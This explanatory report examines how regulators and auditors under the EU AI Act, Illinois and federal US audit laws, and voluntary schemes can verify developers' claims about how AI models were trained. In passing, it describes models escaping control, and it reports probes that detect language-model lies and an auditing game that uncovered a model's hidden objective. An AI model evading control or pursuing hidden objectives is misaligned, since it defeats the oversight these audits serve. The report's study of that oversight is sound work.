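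Suppose the new tests show that the system wrongly flags 2% of women over 60, and the assessor traces this to a training set with very few older faces. The notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what was wrong with the data. The company then has to retrain the system before it can apply again. Adding a warning to the manual, or asking guards to double-check older visitors, would not fix the breach of the data requirement. This is a process-based assessment that can force retraining, although the data requirement still depends on what the system is for.

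The company collects more photographs, retrains the system and reapplies, and this time the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. Certificates for the listed high-risk uses last up to four years and are renewable. The company then signs its own declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. In ISO's terms, the certificate is a third-party attestation and the declaration is a first-party one.

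The notified body continues to audit the company's quality management system, and the company must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI. The company must also report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Retraining on new photographs could well be such a change.

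Annex VII does not require anyone to confirm that the company trained the system on the files it handed over. An assessor with full access to a dataset can learn a lot about it, but to link it to the finished weights, they must rely on the company's records and whatever they can infer from testing.

### Missing standards and assessors

This procedure depends on *harmonised standards*, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

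So far the AI Act has only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. The Commission asked for a set of standards in 2023, but the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. Their notice *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to meeting Article 17. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, it covers the organisation and not any particular dataset.

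The data standard, prEN 18284, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* entry, it will include metrics and methods for judging whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, which would give assessors more specific criteria than the wording of Article 10. *Standardised bias?* notes that the Commission's request also asked for ways to detect "proxy discrimination", in which a system treats people differently because of something like a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

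In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport, the convenor of the working group, outlines a June 2025 version of the draft. It has separate chapters on raw data and on labels, each with a section on poisoning, and another chapter on keeping test data independent. The sections on poisoning refer to the work on cybersecurity. Davenport also asks how anyone can standardise legal phrases such as "strictly necessary".

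To save time, the standards organisations decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if national members approve it at the consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, and explains that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. The first data standard could therefore be published with known faults. The process has also drawn complaints about secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make it more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

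If the rules applied today, a biometric provider could not choose self-assessment, because it would have no full set of standards to follow. That may change by December 2027. The Commission wanted the rules to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The rules will therefore start on schedule even if the data standard doesn't exist.

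Notified bodies may also be scarce. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027, because further EU and national measures are needed first. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and then assess the devices. To shorten the process, the Omnibus lets bodies that already work under other product laws submit a single application by 28 January 2028.

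Private assessors are preparing anyway. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes DEKRA, a German testing company, as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. DEKRA would still need a member state to designate it before it could issue certificates under the Act. BSI, the British standards and certification group, launched its own assurance scheme for high-risk biometrics in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

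### Systems that no outsider checks before sale

For most of the listed uses, the provider does the whole assessment itself. A company selling software that ranks job applicants must meet the same data requirements as the stadium company, but nobody outside the company has to examine its training data before the software is used. National authorities can demand the documentation and the datasets later. The Act requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, but it does not list the datasets among the things they must keep.

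Part of the argument for this arrangement is that there are few notified bodies and many high-risk systems, so compulsory outside assessment would create a long queue. Self-assessment also has some force if providers can be fined for false declarations. It is weakest for faults that the provider doesn't want to find and customers can't see, such as a biased training set for a hiring system.

The rules also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the provider later makes significant changes to the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

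The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It does not cover models made and used solely for scientific research. An assessor may still examine how a high-risk system was trained once the provider seeks to sell it, since Annex IV is largely about development. But these rules give nobody a right to observe the training, and a model that is never released may never be assessed.

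Companies often build high-risk systems on models they didn't train. Suppose the hiring company fine-tunes another developer's language model on a few thousand CVs. Nearly all of the model's knowledge would still come from the original developer's training run. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the hiring company needs to comply. It doesn't explicitly require this to include the original training data, and a large developer would have good reason to refuse to share it.

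### General-purpose models

The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk system meets the relevant requirements. A large language model is a *general-purpose AI model*, which the Act regulates in a separate chapter that does not require conformity assessment. Most of the five sample claims are about such models, so the procedure in Annex VII would not normally cover them.

Developers of these models do have to document their training, and this duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The documentation must describe the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, where the data came from, how the developer filtered it, and the computing power used. Developers give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Free and open-source models are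 exempt unless they pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which makes Claim 3 a legal question in Europe. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, this total includes all computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. These steps would take the model from the earlier example over the threshold if they needed more than another 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Their documentation must also describe how they aligned and fine-tuned the model, so the AI Office could see a developer's own account of the training behind Claim 5. The documentation requirements do not mention written reasoning, the subject of Claim 4.

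The public sees less, through a summary of training content that each developer must publish using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. For text copied from the web, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. It must also name any models on the market that it used to generate synthetic training data, which may help an assessor concerned about traits inherited from those models. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

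A newspaper that finds its website in the summary has good evidence against Claim 1. It learns much less if the website is missing, because the site may have fallen below the top 10%, or the newspaper's articles may have come from other websites or from a private collection that the summary describes only in general terms.

The Commission also promotes a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for suitable evaluators and can't find any. They also send the AI Office a report describing the model's training method and data, the principles the model should follow, and how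 it should rank them. The Code gives data filtering as an example of a safety measure, which is relevant to Claim 2.

These evaluators mainly judge how a model behaves, and the Code does not require them to certify the developer's account of the model's training. The Code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

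Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce its requests for information with fines, and to evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It may demand access through the model's interface or other technical means, including the source code. The power to evaluate does not expressly mention training data, so the office would have to request the data as information it needs to judge compliance. A notified body assessing a stadium camera has a clearer right to see training data than the AI Office has for the largest language models. The office is also small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

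The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over products that developers build on their own models, which would include most well-known chatbots. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data and documents. An order to keep records could matter a good deal, because old logs and rejected data are easy to delete. But the Office can enter premises only within the EU, and most leading developers train their models elsewhere.

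The Omnibus also creates one route by which a notified body might examine a frontier model. If a developer used its own general-purpose model to build a high-risk product that needs outside assessment, such as a face-recognition system, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment and delegate it to a notified body. Annex VII would give that body access to "the training, validation, and testing data sets used". The annex does not specify whether this means only the photographs used to adapt the model or also the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

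## What do American audit laws and pledges ask auditors to check?

The main American approach is to require developers of large general-purpose models to write a *frontier AI framework*, a document setting out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most capable models. An outside auditor then checks whether the developer followed it. The auditor will rarely judge a training decision unless the developer has made a promise about it. One federal bill would also have an assessor judge whether the promises are good enough, but Congress has not passed it. The European procedure, which leaves out these models, has a notified body compare a company's training data with requirements in the AI Act.

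### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. A briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. California and New York already had similar laws on frameworks and safety reports, but they did not require these audits. Developers covered by the Illinois act must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

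The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before the signing, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold is ten times the European one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, as they do in Europe, but the act does not mention computing used to generate synthetic data.

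This is a problem for Claim 3, that training compute stayed under a limit. A developer that reports a total just below 10²⁶ has no duty to hire an auditor, so no auditor would check the total. State officials would have to challenge it themselves.

The audit covers compliance with the act's entire section on frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

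The ban on false statements could lead an auditor to examine how a model was trained, even if the framework never mentions training. Suppose a developer announces that it filtered hazardous biology texts out of its training data (Claim 2). The announcement is about managing catastrophic risk, so if it is materially false, the developer has probably breached the section that the auditor is checking. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that says nothing about its data can't breach it in this way.

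The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to do all reading on its premises. The auditor's access to training data probably depends on the framework. If the framework contains no commitments about data, the developer can argue that the auditor doesn't need to see any.

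Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the audit. It may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Data sources, filter settings and grading methods are among the details developers are most likely to treat as trade secrets, so findings about training may be the hardest for the public to see. State officials may not see them either. DLA Piper points out that the act doesn't explicitly entitle any state body to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy. The attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

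A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

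### The federal bill's two audits

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require a similar audit and add a second, more demanding one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. It is drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed the bill as still in committee. That month, OpenAI endorsed parts of it, including independent audits of the largest developers. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Unless the bill passes before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

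The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as Illinois but different financial tests. A private assessor licensed by the government, called an *independent verification organization* (IVO), would carry out the second audit.

| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | Adequacy assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
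| Assessor | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |

In the compliance audit, auditors check whether a developer followed its own rules, with no outside standard for the resulting model. In the adequacy assessment, auditors also judge whether following those rules would produce a good model. The largest developers would need both.

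Under section 4(a), a framework must apply to all of a developer's frontier models and explain how the developer:

1. incorporates widely accepted standards and practices for reducing risk;
2. sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. assesses whether each model has such abilities;
4. uses the results, and any steps taken to reduce the risk, to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
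5. uses third parties to assess the risk and the effectiveness of those steps;
6. updates the framework and decides when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifies and responds to serious safety incidents;
9. governs itself so that staff carry out the framework.

The list includes neither the source of the training data nor the method of training. The Illinois list also omits both, and is nearly the same except for an added item on the risks of using models inside the company. The transparency reports that developers must publish with each new model cover its languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but need not describe its training data.

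The list can still cover training as one of the steps a developer takes to reduce risk, such as filtering out hazardous texts or training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The first item could also cover it if accepted industry practice came to include training standards. The list is only a minimum, and the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue detailed requirements for frameworks, which could include rules on data or training methods.

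The sixth item is of limited help because the bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. A developer that retrained a model but offered it to customers in the same way might argue that it owed no new report, unless the Under Secretary's rules required one.

### Promises that an auditor can test

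Suppose a developer's framework says that, before pretraining, it removes every document that scores above 0.8 on its biology-hazard classifier. The Illinois act and the federal bill both require a developer to comply with its framework, so this statement becomes a specified requirement. An auditor can ask for the filter's code and settings, compare the list of files that went through the filter with the list that went into training, and rerun the classifier on a sample of the training data.

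Suppose that staff added a late batch of scientific papers without filtering them. The auditor finds files in the training list that are missing from the filter's logs and reports a material deviation. In Illinois, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The federal bill would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a 60-day violation could bring penalties of up to $60 million.

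A second developer promises only to "take appropriate steps to limit hazardous capabilities" and doesn't filter its training data. Its auditor has no cutoff score or filter logs to check. If the company can show some safeguard, such as a filter on the model's answers, it will probably pass. The public would then read that the first developer had deviated from its framework and the second had complied, even though the second developer's model had learned from far more hazardous text.

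A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to keep training promises out of its framework, or to make them vague. The Illinois act and the federal bill also both allow a developer to change a promise it expects to break, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which at least makes the change visible.

A developer may promise more because it wants credit from customers for a precise commitment, or because it needs to explain why it considers a powerful model safe enough to release. Federal minimum requirements could also rule out the vaguest wording. But a compliance audit alone gives a developer little reason to add a commitment about training, and some reason to remove one.

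### Whether the promises are good enough

An IVO could criticise the second developer's framework as well as its conduct. If tests showed that the model gave useful help with pathogens, the IVO could find the company's safeguards inadequate and recommend filtering the data and retraining, or a different remedy such as better monitoring of users. The bill does not require an IVO to examine training, so an IVO satisfied with tests of the finished model might never ask how it was trained.

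The Under Secretary would largely determine how closely IVOs examined training. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan describing its tests, measurements and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of it adequate. The bill also calls for regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments, which could require IVOs to review training records or leave that choice to the IVOs.

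The developer would have to give an IVO unredacted records and access to its systems and staff where the work reasonably required them. If the developer withheld training logs and this materially limited the assessment, the IVO would have to describe the limitation in its report. The IVO would send the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.

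The IVO applies a much less precise standard than a drop test. The bill calls for reducing a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $2 billion and could contribute to an accident costing $50 billion. An assessor who puts the chance of the accident at 1% gets an expected loss of $500 million and passes the model. An assessor who puts it at 5% gets $2.5 billion and fails the model. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that probability, so two competent IVOs could examine the same training run and disagree about whether it met the standard.

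After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The bill sets no express fine for rejecting a recommendation to retrain, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development (including training), release or internal use.

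The bill gives IVOs a reason to report every weakness they find, including any in training. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. However, the IVO would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

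Both kinds of audit are about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to create a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Neither audit would help a newspaper worried about its archive (Claim 1). The biology filter in Claim 2 fits their scope best. Whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning (Claim 4) would matter if the developer relied on that reasoning to catch a model evading control. The statement of values in Claim 5 would matter if the developer offered it as a safeguard against the same danger.

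### California and Virginia

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the first, SB 813, as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and convene working groups to identify safety standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the second, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the register need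 not be fully running until January 2029. That is a year after the Illinois audits begin.

These laws could eventually matter for training, because the working groups could choose standards on how developers select data or design graders. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 distinguished audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Those assessments could cover training decisions that no law requires, if someone wrote a suitable standard and a developer volunteered for one.

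*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a newer California proposal, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), would extend the state's rules to model development. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. Her page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), explains that the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which is usually before its public release. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, adds that it would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover many more models.

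In *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the bill would have models independently evaluated "at every step—from development to deployment". It would also let the state's emergency services office order a developer to suspend training. But stopping a dangerous run is different from judging how a developer chose its data or rewards, and Bauer-Kahan's summary lists neither choice among the things evaluators must examine. The evaluators' main advantage may be timing, because someone inside the company during a run can ask about a data change that week, when the people who made it still remember why.

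A companion bill, State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, is more directly relevant to Claim 3. It would require developers to report each month how they divide their computing power among research and development, reducing risk, and serving customers, and would subject those figures to independent verification. The reports could help an assessor spot a large run missing from a developer's account, though they would not give a total for each model.

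Federal law could override both bills. According to Newsweek, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would block for three years any state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. The legislature passed two identical bills, House Bill 797 and Senate Bill 384, as BillTrack50 notes. They became Chapters 425 and 426 of the state's 2026 laws. *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission to examine whether IVOs should assess models against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. If the commission favours the idea, it must also consider whether a state agency could license IVOs. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expected a licensing bill to follow in early 2027 if the study went as intended.

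### The White House accord

The earliest deadline is in a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. In early December, the companies agreed dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026.

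The published deadlines do not specify what the auditors must examine or when they must finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after they are due to hire the auditors. Unless the White House or the companies add further terms, the auditors will start with no common requirement to apply, and each will have to agree with the company paying it on whether the audit covers training.

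## What can records, interviews and certificates establish?

The accord's signatories must hire auditors by 31 December. These auditors can certify how an organisation runs itself, read its records and interview its staff, as auditors in other industries have done for decades. How much they can learn about a model's training this way depends mostly on what the developer lets them see and how much of the rest they are willing to take on trust.

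### Certifying the organisation

The least intrusive method is to certify the developer's management system. Certifiers do this against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, several of which concern training. For instance, the organisation should document how it acquires and selects data, and have a process for recording where the data came from. It may leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a statement of applicability.

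The certifier's auditors first read the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready for a visit, then visit to check whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return for a shorter check at least once a year. A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and covers what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take.

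Auditors can't look at everything, so they sample. Suppose a developer's rules require a manager to approve every new data source. The developer made 400 training runs last year, most of them small, and three used a source that nobody had approved. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random has about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three. If that happens, the auditor records a nonconformity and the developer explains how it will prevent another, but the developer can usually still get its certificate. This is reasonable if the aim is to assess the approval procedure, since three lapses in 400 runs may mean that the procedure mostly works, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about one of those three runs.

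The certificate's scope can also exclude training. A company might certify the department that runs its chatbot but leave out the researchers who made the underlying model. Even a certificate that covers the researchers wouldn't support Claim 1, that the developer used no data from one newspaper's archive, because the standard doesn't prohibit any particular source. The general rules for certifiers require them to stop clients from using a management-system certificate to imply that the certifier has approved a product or process. A developer that cited its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of how it trained a model would be misusing it.

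The certificate gives a later assessor some reason to expect that provenance records exist and that somebody is responsible for them. To learn about a particular training run, the assessor has to read the records.

### A log of the training run

Those records are often scattered. One program tracks experiments, another stores settings, and the reason for a decision may survive only in an email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting the essential facts in a single chronological log. Software would write some entries automatically, and staff would write others when they made a decision. Each entry would give the time, the person or system responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model and dataset, so an auditor could find every entry connected with one model and put them in order.

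For Claim 2, the biology filter, the useful entries might look like this:

| Event | What the entry would contain |
|---|---|
| Dataset registered | Version, origin, number of rows, summary of the filtering, and optionally a fingerprint of the files |
| Approval | Who allowed the dataset to be used, for which model, and why |
| Risk waiver | Who allowed an exception, such as an unfiltered late batch, and on what conditions |
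| Training started | Version of the code, dataset and settings |
| Checkpoint saved | Which model the checkpoint belongs to, with a fingerprint of the weights |
| Evaluation | Test results and what the tests covered |

Ojewale and colleagues call another type of entry an "attestation". It records a statement by staff, for example that a licence permits the use of some data. In ISO's terms this could be at most a declaration, because it comes from the developer.

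To make tampering visible, the software links the entries in a *hash chain*. It computes a fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is entry number i and H is the function that produces the fingerprint. If somebody later edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the log. Recomputing that fingerprint breaks the link to entry 41, and so on to the end. An auditor can replay the chain and find the first mismatch.

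A chain kept only by the developer is weak protection against tampering by the developer. Anyone who controls the whole file can edit entry 40 and recompute every later fingerprint in seconds. The developer can also delete the last ten entries, and the shorter chain will still pass the replay. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures and registering fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. If an auditor received the fingerprint of entry 100 in March, the developer can't rewrite the first 100 entries undetected in September.

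This protection begins only once somebody has written the entry. If an engineer recorded that the filter removed every document scoring above 0.8 when the real setting was 0.95, the chain would preserve the false figure. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software has a related gap, because the engineer types in the model's name and may leave out the dataset's fingerprint. Without that fingerprint, nothing ties the words "version 3" to particular files.

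Entries can also be missing. In the demonstration, an engineer turns on logging by adding a line to the training script, so a run without that line isn't recorded. An auditor who replays the chain can confirm that the stored log is intact, but not that it covers everything the developer did. A log alone therefore can't establish a negative claim, such as Claim 4 about written reasoning.

A log written during training is much better evidence than an account written for the auditor a year later. The developer has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask, and to go undetected, a false entry has to agree with the files, invoices, checkpoints and memories of the people involved.

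The log could also help when several companies share the work, such as when a hiring-software company fine-tunes another developer's language model. Under Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, the developer could give the software company a signed reference to the relevant log entries, with fingerprints and a short summary but none of the data. If the developer later changed its account, the software company could show that it had, but it would still have to trust that the original account was true.

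For alignment, the proposed log would cover the collection of human feedback, the models trained to score answers, and the later training runs that used them. An auditor examining Claim 5 could use these entries, along with the approvals and the reasons for them, to learn who chose the graders and for what purpose, but not whether the choice had the intended effect. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the log establishes the order of events but not their causes.

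Interviews can fill some of the gaps. An auditor might ask three data engineers separately what happens when a new batch of papers arrives the night before a training run. If the written rule requires a filter and two of them describe a way around it, the auditor knows which logs to ask for. Interviews are usually better for finding a problem than for ruling one out, because people forget and a company can coach them. But it is harder to keep several people to the same false story than to leave a line out of a script.

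### Four levels of assurance

The confidence an audit deserves depends on which of these things the auditor did and how much access the developer gave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make this explicit. An auditor would state the level along with the conclusion, so that readers know what the auditor took on trust. The estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain.

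| Level | What the auditor sees of training | What the audit could miss | Cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The developer's written statements about training; several checkpoints, through an interface | Undisclosed runs, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, subsets of training data, records of how computing power was divided | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
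| AAL-3, high | All training data, detailed logs, a full account of computing power, "proof of training" | Collusion, sabotaged monitoring, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

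At AAL-1, an auditor could do little more than repeat what the developer said about any of the five sample claims. The auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and reading a limited set of documents. The auditor would typically conclude that the tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability, which may be valuable but concerns the system's behaviour rather than its training.

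An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. For the biology filter, the auditor could compare a sample of the logs with the developer's policy, look through part of the data, and interview the staff who ran the filter. This might well expose the batch of papers that someone forgot to filter, but probably not one that someone had hidden, because at this level the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

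AAL-3 gives the auditor all the training data. An auditor checking Claim 1 can therefore search for the newspaper's name, its web address and sentences from its articles, rather than rely on a sample that might not include any of the articles. The auditor still needs a reason to believe that these files produced the model. "Proof of training", a check that links the data to the weights, is meant to provide one.

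The full account of computing power matters for the same reason, since unrecorded training still uses chips. Suppose a developer reports a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations under a limit of 10²⁵. In the same quarter, its chips could have performed 3 × 10²⁵ operations at their usual efficiency, but its records account for only 2.2 × 10²⁵, including the reported run. The missing 8 × 10²⁴ might be idle time or work for customers. If it was further training of the same model, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁵ and Claim 3 would be false. Until the developer accounts for the missing operations, its records can't support the claim.

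AAL-4 is for cases in which the developer may be cheating with a government's resources. Brundage and colleagues have in mind an agreement between the United States and China, with unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers and chips that report on their own activity. In January 2026, they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

They also warn that an audit can be accurate about one model and misleading about the company. A developer has many checkpoints, internal research models and versions made for particular customers, and it will probably offer the best documented one for audit. An AAL-2 auditor would therefore use a statistical signature to confirm that the audited model is the one customers are using. For a claim about a training stage, the records would also have to cover every checkpoint the model descended from.

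An AAL-2 audit costs about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois act, which is $1 million. A developer deciding purely on cost would have little reason to buy a more thorough audit than the law required. The levels measure confidence in the facts, so two AAL-3 auditors who had seen every log and file could still disagree about Claim 5.

### How much access is enough?

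Auditors ask for deep access to models because they assume that more is better, but developers resist because it exposes trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deep access helps. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how deep its access to the model was, how many queries it got, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

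In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a simple model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can measure with more queries.

In the next task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on the same scale as *EvalDetectBench*, on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the raw number behind the prediction, by 0.06 with the layer of the model nearest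 the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data hardly helped.

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the layer nearest the output raised a probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. But the probes had learned to recognise a particular type of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on types they hadn't seen, and for some types extra access made the results worse.

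So an auditor can only sometimes make up for less access with more queries. Other auditing methods might do better than these probes with the same resources, and the fairness and manipulation tests used very small models. None of the tasks concerned how a model was trained, although Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to training data, documents and logs. They also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

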